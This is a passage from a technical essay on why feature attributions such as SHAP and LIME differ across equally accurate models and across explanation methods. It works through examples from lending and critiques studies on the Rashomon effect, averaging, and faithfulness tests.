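Fixing every setting makes explanations of one model repeatable. But the lender could have trained another, equally accurate model on the same data and refused the same applicant for different reasons. How much this matters depends on how much the data limit which features a good model can use.

### When the data cannot choose

Suppose an outcome follows the rule

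outcome = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ + noise

where the noise and all three features have variance 1, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of r, and x₃ is independent of both. A model that shifts some weight d from x₂ to x₁ has weights of 1 + d and 1 − d. Its predictions change by d(x₁ − x₂), which adds 2d²(1 − r) to the expected squared error. The lowest possible error is 1. If any model with an error of at most 1.02 counts as equally accurate, d can be as large as √[0.01/(1 − r)].

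| Correlation r | Weight on x₁ in equally accurate models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 2 |

All of these models belong to the Rashomon set. A feature's average absolute SHAP value under marginal masking is proportional to the size of its weight, so at r = 0.99 SHAP assigns the pair's entire attribution to x₁ in one good model and to x₂ in another. A larger test set could show that both models are slightly worse than one with equal weights, but not that either is better than the other, because their expected errors are exactly equal.

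Boosted trees tend to favor one of two correlated features. The first tree splits on whichever feature looks slightly better in the training sample, which leaves the other feature little to explain in later trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) names this effect and uses it to explain why retraining boosted trees reorders correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives that the first feature gets 1/(1 − r²) splits for each split on the other, or 5.3 at a correlation of r = 0.9. The ratios measured in XGBoost at that correlation were smaller, at 2.0 for one-split trees, 1.3 for trees of depth three and 1.9 for depth six. Random forests train their trees independently, so their ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. The LASSO keeps one feature of the pair and drops the other.

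### One ranking for every good model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, turns this problem into a theorem. It asks whether a ranking of features can have three properties at once:

- **Faithful:** feature j ranks above feature k whenever the model's attribution gives j the larger score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same whichever model the training run produced.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

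"Faithful" here means only that the ranking follows the attribution scores, whether or not those scores describe the model accurately.

The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for the second model. But a faithful ranking of the second model puts k above j, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

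The proof is this short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The paper justifies the assumption by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged. Features x₁ and x₂ above meet this condition, but real pairs such as income and account balance rarely meet it exactly.

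The swapping argument doesn't use the correlation, although the paper treats correlation as essential and lists r = 0 as a way to avoid the problem. In the first row of the table above, weights of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) are both good but rank the features in opposite orders. Correlation changes how far the scores can move, and therefore how different two effects must be before retraining stops reversing their order. The paper's simulations with XGBoost fit this reading. The table below gives the percentage of comparisons in which two features changed places, by the difference between their true effects.

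| Correlation | No difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 44 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Features with equal effects swapped places about half the time at every correlation. The row for 0.9 is uncertain because a second set of runs in the same paper had no swaps once the difference between effects reached 0.2.

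The theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal effects and equivalent causal roles. In the earlier two-feature example, conditional masking brought the scores from different models much closer together but didn't change which feature ranked first in each model, so rankings can still differ between models.

How much the theorem matters depends on what the explanation is for. The paper describes a credit model with two correlated features, income and the ratio of debt to income. Whether a refusal letter cites income or debt depends on the training run, so the paper calls the letter a coin flip. Yet each letter may be true of the model that made the decision. A lender explaining the model it uses can give up stability and still tell the applicant why that model refused them. The lender made the arbitrary choice earlier, when it picked one of several equally good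 models. The same reasoning applies to the paper's claim that fairness audits become coin flips, because two auditors who examine two training runs are examining different models. The instability is a much more serious obstacle for a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the world.

### Averaging over retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a remedy called DASH, which trains many models independently, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages those values across the models. DASH does not change the model in use.

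On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, pairs of correlated features swapped ranks in 18.7 per cent of comparisons between single models and in 3.7 per cent of comparisons between averages over 25 models. Bootstrapping a single model's SHAP values didn't help (18.8 per cent), because it only addresses estimation error. Ranking two features only when their confidence intervals didn't overlap cut reversals to 3.1 per cent but left about 18 of the 40 pairs unranked.

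The number of models needed for a 5 per cent risk of getting a pair in the wrong order is about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. A gap half as large as its standard deviation takes 11 models. For the hardest pair in a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size, the formula gives about 120. In the experiment the pair still changed places 30 per cent of the time with 25 models, and stopped doing so with 50.

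Averaging gives up completeness, since features with equal effects should tie rather than be ranked. In practice, their averages over 25 models will almost always differ slightly, so sorting puts them in a random order that looks like a finding. The paper therefore adds a test that treats two features as tied when the average gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. Averaging also describes models of this kind in general, not the lender's own model. The refused applicant would learn which features such models tend to use, even if the lender's model ignores one of them.

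### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Retraining varies the model within one class, whereas *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, March 2026) compared different classes on 24 datasets. The study trained three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on each dataset with three random seeds. It kept only the test rows that all five models gave the same label, about 68 per cent of the total, and computed the rank correlation between the SHAP values of each pair of models.

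The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons. The paper describes its margin of ±0.31 as wide, but the standard formula gives 0.31 percentage points for that many independent comparisons, so the interval appears to be very narrow. It is also too narrow, because the comparisons are not independent. Each row contributes ten of them, and the rows come from only 24 datasets. The spread between datasets is more informative. The share was 12 per cent on a banknote dataset with four features and 61 per cent on a text dataset with 856.

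Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 when a tree model was paired with logistic regression. The difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. A second experiment added neural networks and another linear model.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10% |
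| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 49% |

The attributions for two neural networks agreed barely more than those for a linear model and a tree model. Model class affects how closely attributions agree, but using two models of the same class does not guarantee similar attributions.

The models also disagreed on the most important features. On Adult Census, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top three features for 99.5 per cent of 200 people with the same predicted label. The top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for reliance on sex would flag logistic regression but not XGBoost. On COMPAS, XGBoost gave most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression to age. The paper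 reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations for one such defendant, but the weights it lists give about 0.66. Two explanations can therefore have different top features and still pass the 0.5 threshold.

Some of the gap between trees and linear models may come from the explanation methods. Thackshanaramana B used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, which can mask features differently and explain different outputs. Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP was too small to matter, but when LIME was used for every model on five of the datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes the fall to LIME's linear fits, which make all models look more linear. That is plausible, but using one method for all the models could also have contributed.

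The paper's self-described central result is weaker than it looks. XGBoost models trained on identical data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with each other, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The correlation was perfect, with no variation, because the seed changed nothing. By default, XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, which leaves nothing to randomise, so the experiment compared identical models. The short code recipe for DASH in *The Attribution Impossibility* also changes only the seed, so with the default settings it averages 25 copies of one model. The models can differ only if the user switches on random sampling of rows or features.

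### Do interactions alone cause the gap?

Thackshanaramana B also offers a theorem about models that agree on every row's label. As the data grow, the attributions of two such tree models should converge, while those of a tree model and a linear model should remain different if the true relationship contains an interaction. Without interactions, the difference should be zero.

Models that assign the same labels can still assign different scores, and SHAP software normally explains scores or probabilities. For example, suppose two lenders check three yes-or-no features and approve anyone who scores above 1.5.

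| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, lender A | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Weights, lender B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| SHAP values for an applicant with all three, lender A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| SHAP values for the same applicant, lender B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

No single feature reaches the 1.5 threshold, but any two together exceed it, so the lenders make the same decision about every possible applicant. If the features are independent coin flips, the two models' SHAP rankings for this applicant are exact opposites. Both models are linear and have no interactions.

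The theorem still wouldn't hold if SHAP were applied to the labels instead of the scores. With a given background, SHAP depends only on the model's output for each input. A tree model and a linear model that label every possible row identically would then have identical attributions, without the gap that the theorem predicts.

The claim about interactions also fails, because a curved relationship is enough to keep the models apart. Suppose two independent features, a and b, follow the standard normal distribution, and the true log-odds of the outcome are eᵃ − e⁻ᵇ. These log-odds are additive. With enough data, boosted trees can learn both curves. Logistic regression can fit only a weighted sum, and the symmetry of the problem gives it equal weights, w(a + b). Both sets of log-odds are positive exactly when a + b is positive, so the two models agree on every label. Here are their SHAP values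 in the row where a = 1.5 and b = 1.8:

| Model | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 2.83 | 1.48 |
| Logistic regression | 1.5w | 1.8w |

The trees rank a first and logistic regression ranks b first, however large the dataset is. Interactions may well contribute to the gap on real data, but comparing the banknotes with the text dataset can't show how much, because the text dataset has over 200 times as many features. Comparing logistic regression with boosted one-split trees, which are also additive in log-odds, would be a better test.

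### Does more data bring models together?

Within one class of model, more data should make attributions more consistent. As the estimates become more precise, fewer models remain plausible and the range of weights in the first table narrows. If two features have different effects, their ranking eventually stops changing.

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested this on five datasets. For each, they selected the three best models from a list of 17 types, trained them on 16 rows, then 32, 64 and so on, and compared their SHAP values on test data. Explanations varied a great deal when the models were trained on fewer than 128 rows, and generally converged as the samples grew. The table gives the rank correlation between sample size and agreement. The consensus is the average explanation from all the models at the largest sample size.

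| Dataset | Rows | Agreement between retrained versions of a model | Agreement of each model with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Framingham heart study | 4,240 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Student | 100 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. After correction for multiple tests, only the COMPAS result in the third column is significant. The convergence in the last column is partly built in, because the consensus is partly based on the models trained on the largest samples.

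The exceptions show that 128 rows is not a general threshold. The Student dataset has only 100 rows, yet its models agreed early, probably because the task was easy. Their accuracy was at least 96 per cent. On German Credit, the models predicted barely better than chance even with all the data, so they hardly count as good models. Poiret and colleagues also found that models trained on very small samples could agree closely while predicting badly, then diverge and converge again as the data grew.

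The number of rows per feature may be a better guide than the total number of rows. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) divided the number of cases in the smaller class by the number of features. They tested two global versions of the Shapley value: Shapley effects, which divide the variation in a model's output among the features, and SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance among them. On four synthetic datasets, they checked how consistently each method selected the top features across 100 bootstrap samples.

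| Model | Smaller-class cases per feature | Shapley effects | SAGE | Average absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | not tested |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Wallsberger and colleagues found that, with XGBoost, Shapley effects and SAGE almost never found the correct set of features at 100 cases per feature but did so most of the time at 200. The model's AUC was 1.0 in both settings, so a perfect AUC did not guarantee that these methods would find the correct features.

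With two points per model, the study can't locate a threshold. It also didn't vary sample size alone. The logistic regression datasets had 53 and 14 features, and the XGBoost datasets differed in class balance.

### Neural networks with different starting weights

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets, changing only the random starting weights, and kept those within 5 per cent of the best accuracy. The remaining networks had nearly indistinguishable output probabilities, but their attributions differed widely. Some of the variation under LIME and Kernel SHAP may be sampling noise, because the researchers used only 300 samples per explanation on data with up to 34 features.

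Müller and colleagues also tested whether the same attribution methods disagree with each other in every network. For each network, they ranked the ten possible pairs of five methods from most to least similar, then compared these rankings between networks using Kendall's tau. When they measured similarity by shared top features, the average tau was between 0.63 and 0.66, with standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.31.

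Those averages make the rankings look more stable than they were, because Müller and colleagues dropped every tau with a p-value of 0.05 or more. For ten items, that removes values between about −0.5 and 0.5. Positive values alone couldn't produce such large standard deviations, so the order of the pairs must have been largely reversed between some networks. An analyst who finds that two methods agree on one network therefore can't assume they will agree on another, even if the two networks predict equally well.

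Rankings based on the straight-line distance between the scores were much steadier, with an average tau of about 0.95 on two of the datasets. This steadiness may reflect the units of the scores more than the explanations. On the breast cancer data, the plain gradient and integrated gradients were the second most similar pair by distance, but for about half the networks they were the least similar pair by top features.

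In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested three sources of randomness separately: the starting weights, the order of the training data and the random dropout of units. They trained 100 networks for each setting, varying one source and holding the other two fixed. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in top features. The 2023 experiment varied only the starting weights, so it probably found more diversity than reshuffling the data would have produced.

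Apicella and colleagues also found that a larger Rashomon set doesn't imply less agreement between its models' explanations. Changing the starting weights gave the smallest sets, because accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best one. Reshuffling the data usually gave the largest sets, but the networks in them tended to share more top features.

### Reporting only what good models share

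The main alternative to averaging is to stop requiring a complete ranking. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) propose ranking one feature as more important than another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees. Pairs of features on which the models disagree are left unranked relative to each other, so the result is a partial order.

In the first example, with a correlation of 0.9 and an error tolerance of 2 per cent, every good linear model gives x₁ more weight than x₃, by at least about 0.15. The same is true of x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are incomparable. Averaging would still rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃, since a feature that scores higher in every model also scores higher on average. However, it would usually also rank one of x₁ and x₂ above the other, for no good reason.

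At a correlation of 0.99, the partial order ranks no feature above another. A good model can ignore either x₁ or x₂, so neither always outranks x₃. However, x₁ and x₂ together outrank x₃ in every good model, which scoring them as a group would show.

The choice of tolerance is another weak point. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, raising it from 2 to 5 per cent would admit models that rank x₃ above x₁, so the two features could no longer be ranked. The data don't determine the right tolerance, and an analyst who wants a tidy explanation can choose a small one.

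Checking every good model is also hard. Laberge and colleagues do it for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, whose structure makes the search manageable. For other models, analysts have to rely on a sample, which can miss the models that disagree. If 5 per cent of the good models rank two features in the opposite order from the rest, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about 28 per cent of the time. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng propose searching for a small set of good models with deliberately diverse attributions, which should make the sample less likely to miss disagreement.

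A check that takes less computation uses the models that an analyst has already trained while choosing one. Thackshanaramana B averages the rank correlation between these models' explanations of a single row. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the average was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the same datasets as the results, so they may work less well on other data.

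The results of both checks depend on which models are included. A comparison that holds for every good linear model may fail for boosted trees that predict just as well, as it did for a and b.

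## Does agreement between methods show that an explanation is right?

Many analysts treat agreement between attribution methods as a sign that an explanation is right. The reasoning is the same as for witnesses to a crime. Two people who saw it separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a story they both tell is probably true. Applied to attribution, the argument has three premises:

1. Each method usually gives the right answer.
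2. The methods measure the same thing.
3. Their mistakes are independent.

If all three hold, agreement is strong evidence. Suppose a lender's model has ten features, and SHAP and LIME each identify the most important one correctly for 70 per cent of applicants. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features. Both methods are right for 49 per cent of applicants and pick the same wrong feature for 1 per cent, so when they agree, they are right 98 per cent of the time.

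The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose instead that a common cause leads both methods to the same wrong feature for 20 per cent of applicants, while each method is still right for 70 per cent of all applicants.

| Mistakes | How often the methods agree | How often a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 50% | 98% |
| Common cause for 20% of applicants | 81% | 75% |

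The methods now agree more often, but their agreement adds little to the 70 per cent accuracy of either one alone.

### What agreement can rule out

Some mistakes are independent across methods. Sampling noise in LIME is unrelated to sampling noise in Kernel SHAP, and a coding error in one method rarely affects the other. Selbæk and Hammer found such an error while developing their software. For regression models, the standard LIME package stores its coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another. Code that reads the wrong one gets the sign of every coefficient backwards, which an analyst who also ran SHAP would probably notice.

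In *XALIGN* (October 2026), Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues present a visual tool that shows TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME scores side by side, along with rules extracted from the same random forest. They argue that a pattern found by several methods is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but warn that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct or fair, or that a feature causes the outcome.

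On German Credit, all three attribution methods associated savings below 100 Deutschmarks with bad credit risk, and the rules supported this. They were also broadly consistent in linking long loans and large amounts to higher predicted risk. For the applicant's other instalment plans, however, the three methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

That conflict doesn't show which side was wrong. The tool counts how many rules mention a range of values, not how many applicants those rules affect, so a rarely used branch of a tree can raise the count while affecting few predictions. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three methods are versions of SHAP. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged the agreement by eye, from scores averaged over many applicants.

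Three experts tried the tool on weather data. All agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model made a prediction. This fits the tool's more modest use, which is to find places where an explanation needs checking.

Disagreement can provide firmer information than agreement. If n rankings have an average rank correlation of a with each other, their average correlation with any one correct ranking can be at most

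√[(1 + (n − 1)a) / n]

Kim reports a rank correlation of −0.47 between SHAP and LIME on Adult Census, which means that their average correlation with any single correct ranking can't exceed about 0.51. Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee a minimum, because two identical rankings can both be the exact reverse of the correct one.

### Mistakes that SHAP and LIME share

SHAP with marginal masking and LIME both run the model on artificial rows that ignore the correlations between features. This gives their mistakes a common cause. For example, suppose a lender's table records home ownership twice, once from the application form and once from a credit file, and the two columns always match. The model is

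score = 0.4 × savings + form − file

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For every real applicant, the last two terms cancel and only savings affects the score. Here are the attributions for an applicant with savings and a home, if half of all applicants have savings and, independently, half own homes.

| Method | Savings | Home ownership, form | Home ownership, file |
|---|---|---|---|
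| Marginal SHAP | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| LIME | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP and LIME agree on every sign, and both rank the two home ownership columns above savings. Their scores correctly describe what the model would do if the two columns could differ. But an applicant who wants to know why the lender treated them differently from other people would learn nothing useful from the two largest scores.

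Adding more methods might not help, because occlusion and permutation importance also create rows in which the two columns differ. A majority vote would then go against conditional SHAP, the only method in the table that uses realistic rows. A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness by building a model that behaves differently on artificial rows. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues note that such adversarial models can manipulate both SHAP and LIME.

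### The same score for models that behave differently

Methods can also agree exactly, with no estimation error, and still give no information about the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that satisfy completeness (the summing property described earlier) and linearity. Linearity means that in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

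For example, suppose an applicant has an income of 40 thousand, and the baseline is an accepted applicant with an income of 80 thousand. The table shows three possible additive models. In all of them, an income of 80 thousand adds 0.8 more to the score than an income of 40 thousand.

| Income's effect on the score | Effect of a small raise at 40 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 40 to 80 | Helps | −0.8 |
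| Flat from 30 to 50, then rises | None | −0.8 |
| Falls from 30 to 50, then rises | Hurts | −0.8 |

Every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, gives income the same score in all three models. The score correctly describes the gap between the two applicants, but it doesn't show whether earning a little more would help the refused applicant, so the methods' agreement doesn't help answer that question. The plain gradient would distinguish the three models.

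Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods can agree on an attribution that does not reflect how the model behaves near the row. For almost any local response to a feature, and any number chosen as that feature's attribution, some model has that response and gets that number from every complete and linear method. The proof changes the model away from the row, where the baseline is, until the attribution equals the chosen number.

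They then consider a user who has to decide between two descriptions of the local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling", using only the attribution. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly identifying a falling model, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly identifying a rising one. For any decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

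The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the type of model is flexible enough to change shape between the neighbourhood and those values. Neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The models in the table show that additivity doesn't prevent the problem, even though it guarantees agreement between many methods. The theorem also concerns a single score, whereas plotting SHAP values for many incomes would show the shape of each curve in the table.

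A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but trained models might not be the worst case. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they varied each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and reran the model.

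SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. They did better partly because the questions were about local changes, and these three methods measure local slopes. A test about the gap between two distant applicants could have favoured SHAP.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model directly. For the applicant in the table, a few predictions at incomes slightly above 40 would be enough. To check ten features together, they estimate that about 20,000 predictions would detect a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's slope is never steeper than 1.

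### Agreement among accurate models

Researchers often want to know about the world rather than the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Only 7 per cent of the papers used both methods, so most couldn't have compared the two methods' results.

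To test when this inference works, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets with known answers. Each had 5,000 rows and one of the 81 combinations of these settings:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of features | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Number of squared terms | 0, 5 or 10 |
| Number of interaction terms | 0, 5 or 10 |

A formula with random coefficients combined the features into a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers trained several types of model on each dataset, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, then used SHAP and LIME to explain the best one.

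They scored the explanations on importance and direction. For importance, they ranked the features by average absolute score and compared this ranking with the one the same method gave when applied to the true formula. For direction, they changed one feature at a time and checked whether the explanation and the true outcome moved the same way, then averaged the direction scores over the five features with the largest attributions.

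Both scores were high on average but much lower on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correct one, and LIME gave the correct direction only about half the time, which is close to chance.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether agreement could have identified the bad cases. For each dataset, they selected ten models with accuracies within 3 percentage points of one another, a small sample of the Rashomon set. They measured how closely the models' importance rankings agreed and how often the models made the same predictions. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with correctness across the datasets.

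| Agreement among the ten models | Correct importance ranking | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| LIME rankings | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Predictions, compared with SHAP's correctness | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Predictions, compared with LIME's correctness | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Agreement between rankings was a good guide to whether the importance ranking was correct, but a poor guide to whether the direction of each feature's effect was correct. One likely reason is that ranking by absolute score ignores signs, so ten models could all rank income first even if some had learned the wrong direction. For SHAP, agreement between predictions was as good a guide to direction as agreement between explanations, although the paper describes agreement between explanations as consistently more informative.

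This is the best evidence for the witness argument, but the agreement is between ten models explained by one method. It doesn't show that agreement between SHAP and LIME on a single model is evidence that their explanations are right. Like the Bank of England simulation, it also measures whether explanations are true of the data rather than whether they are faithful to the model.

The correlation of 0.79 makes sense if the models' errors were mostly independent. If two rankings each have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other should be about 0.81. If each has a correlation of only 0.7 with the truth, that figure should be about 0.49. So when errors are independent, agreement rises with correctness. The simulated data had thousands of rows and little noise, which made independent errors unusually likely. A small or biased sample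 could cause all ten models to make the same errors.

These results also don't include the method's own errors. The correct ranking for LIME comes from applying LIME to the true formula, so a distortion that affects the model and the formula equally doesn't count as an error.

Of the four properties, only correlation significantly reduced agreement between the explanations, and its effect was small. This small effect is weak evidence about ordinary tables, because only one pair of features was correlated, even in datasets with 30 features. At a correlation of 1, the two features were identical, so no model could have learned from the data which one the formula used.

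More interactions and squared terms made the models' predictions agree less but had no significant effect on agreement between their explanations. An analyst therefore can't use a dataset's complexity to predict whether the explanations will agree.

### Training a model so that methods agree

If agreement is desirable, a developer can train for it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this by adding a second goal to the training of neural networks. The usual loss penalises wrong predictions. Theirs also penalises a low correlation between two attributions of the same prediction:

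loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The setting λ determines how much weight training gives to agreement. The disagreement term combines the correlation between the scores with the correlation between their ranks, because either can be high while the other is low. The researchers replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation, because ranks change in jumps and would not give the training algorithm a usable gradient.

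The training penalty rewarded agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. If the gradient at a row matches the average gradient along the path from the baseline to that row, the simplest explanation is that the gradient hardly changes along the path, so the penalty pushes the network towards a linear function. This reasoning applies to the average gradient itself, before integrated gradients multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline.

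On California housing data with seven features, training with λ = 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between the two methods from 87 to 96 per cent on new rows. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 to 79 per cent, although the training had used neither. Random rankings would score 50 per cent. On electricity prices, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

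Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the networks might have learned to produce meaningless explanations that happened to match. To check, they added columns of random numbers and counted how often one appeared among the top five features.

| Data and method | Ordinary training | Training for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Bank marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | under 1% |

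On the electricity data, a random ranking would include at least one of these columns more than 98 per cent of the time. The explanations had clearly not become meaningless. But the test doesn't show that they were faithful. A network can learn to rely on a random column by mistake, and a faithful explanation would then rank that column highly. The test also can't detect errors in how a method ranks the useful features.

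The higher agreement came from changing the model. The change may well have made the new network easier to describe, which helps a developer who can still choose a model. But it can't help an auditor explain a network already in use, and it doesn't show that the original explanations were right. It also makes the level of agreement less useful as a warning sign, since two methods may now match because training penalized disagreement, even if their explanations are poor.

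### Averaging over methods

Instead of choosing between conflicting methods, an analyst could average their scores. This works when the methods estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. If two methods have errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between those errors is c, the average has a typical error of

σ × √[(1 + c) / 2]

If two methods have equally large, independent errors, averaging their attributions reduces the typical error by 29 per cent. The reduction is only 5 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the errors are independent but one method's are three times as large as the other's, the typical error of the average is about 58 per cent larger than that of the better method alone.

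When methods measure different things, averaging their scores gives the result of a comparison nobody asked for. For the refused applicant in the opening example, gradient times input gave income a score of 0.80 and missed payments a score of −0.60, while SHAP gave −0.20 and −0.30. The averages, 0.30 and −0.45, are the correct scores for comparing the applicant with someone who earns 25 thousand and has half a missed payment.

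The scale of the scores matters too. When Selbæk and Hammer added up the effects in each explanation on their 13 datasets, SHAP reproduced 80 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions and LIME 54 per cent. With a separate scaling factor for each feature, the figures rose to 82 and 76 per cent. Much of the original gap arose because LIME's regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, which made its effects too small. Averaging raw scores would therefore give LIME less weight than SHAP for a reason unrelated to its quality.

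Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining methods improved stability and rank agreement, but neither of these improvements shows that the explanations were correct. The evidence on averaging over models is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues report conflicting results from averaging explanations over their ten models. In the main text, they report that averaging improved SHAP's account of direction. In the appendix, they report that it made direction significantly worse but improved LIME's importance rankings. Whichever report is right, averaging didn't eliminate the bad cases.

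### Tests of faithfulness can conflict too

Agreement between methods can't establish that an explanation is right. Researchers have proposed many ways to test explanations against the model instead, but these tests don't always agree either.

Selbæk and Hammer tried several of these tests in September 2026 on explanations they had deliberately damaged. They either added noise to the curve showing each feature's effect or shuffled its values, so that a low income might be given the effect of a high one. A good test should score the original explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each test did so, including their own, which measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions.

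| Test | Preferred the original to a noisy version | Preferred the original to a shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | almost 100% |
| Reproducing the predictions | 93% | almost 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% |

The noise in the middle column had a standard deviation half that of the curve. The damaged version usually scored better on sparseness and complexity because both scores improve when importance is concentrated on a few features, and noise can cause this by inflating the importance of some features. A study that reports these scores alongside faithfulness could easily lead readers to think that a better score means a more accurate explanation.

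Max-sensitivity did well, but it measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so even the earlier method that gave age a score of 1 for every model would get a perfect result. Max-sensitivity's success here shows only that it can detect this kind of damage. The experiment may also favour the researchers' own test, since both work with curves.

Infidelity multiplies each feature's score by a small change in that feature, adds up the results, and compares the total with the actual change in the output. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that shuffled explanations did better on this measure because shuffling preserves the size of the scores. Another possible reason is that the calculation treats the scores as slopes, whereas the curves describe contributions.

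That difference is enough to make two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. In the earlier model 3a + b, at the row where a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradient is (3, 1) and the SHAP values are (0.3, 2). The gradient predicts the effect of every small change exactly, so it does better on infidelity. Faithfulness correlation replaces features with a reference value, here the mean, and measures how well the scores correlate with the resulting changes in output. Replacing a changes the output by 0.3, and replacing b changes it by 2. The SHAP values have a correlation of 1 with these changes, and the gradient has a correlation of −1.

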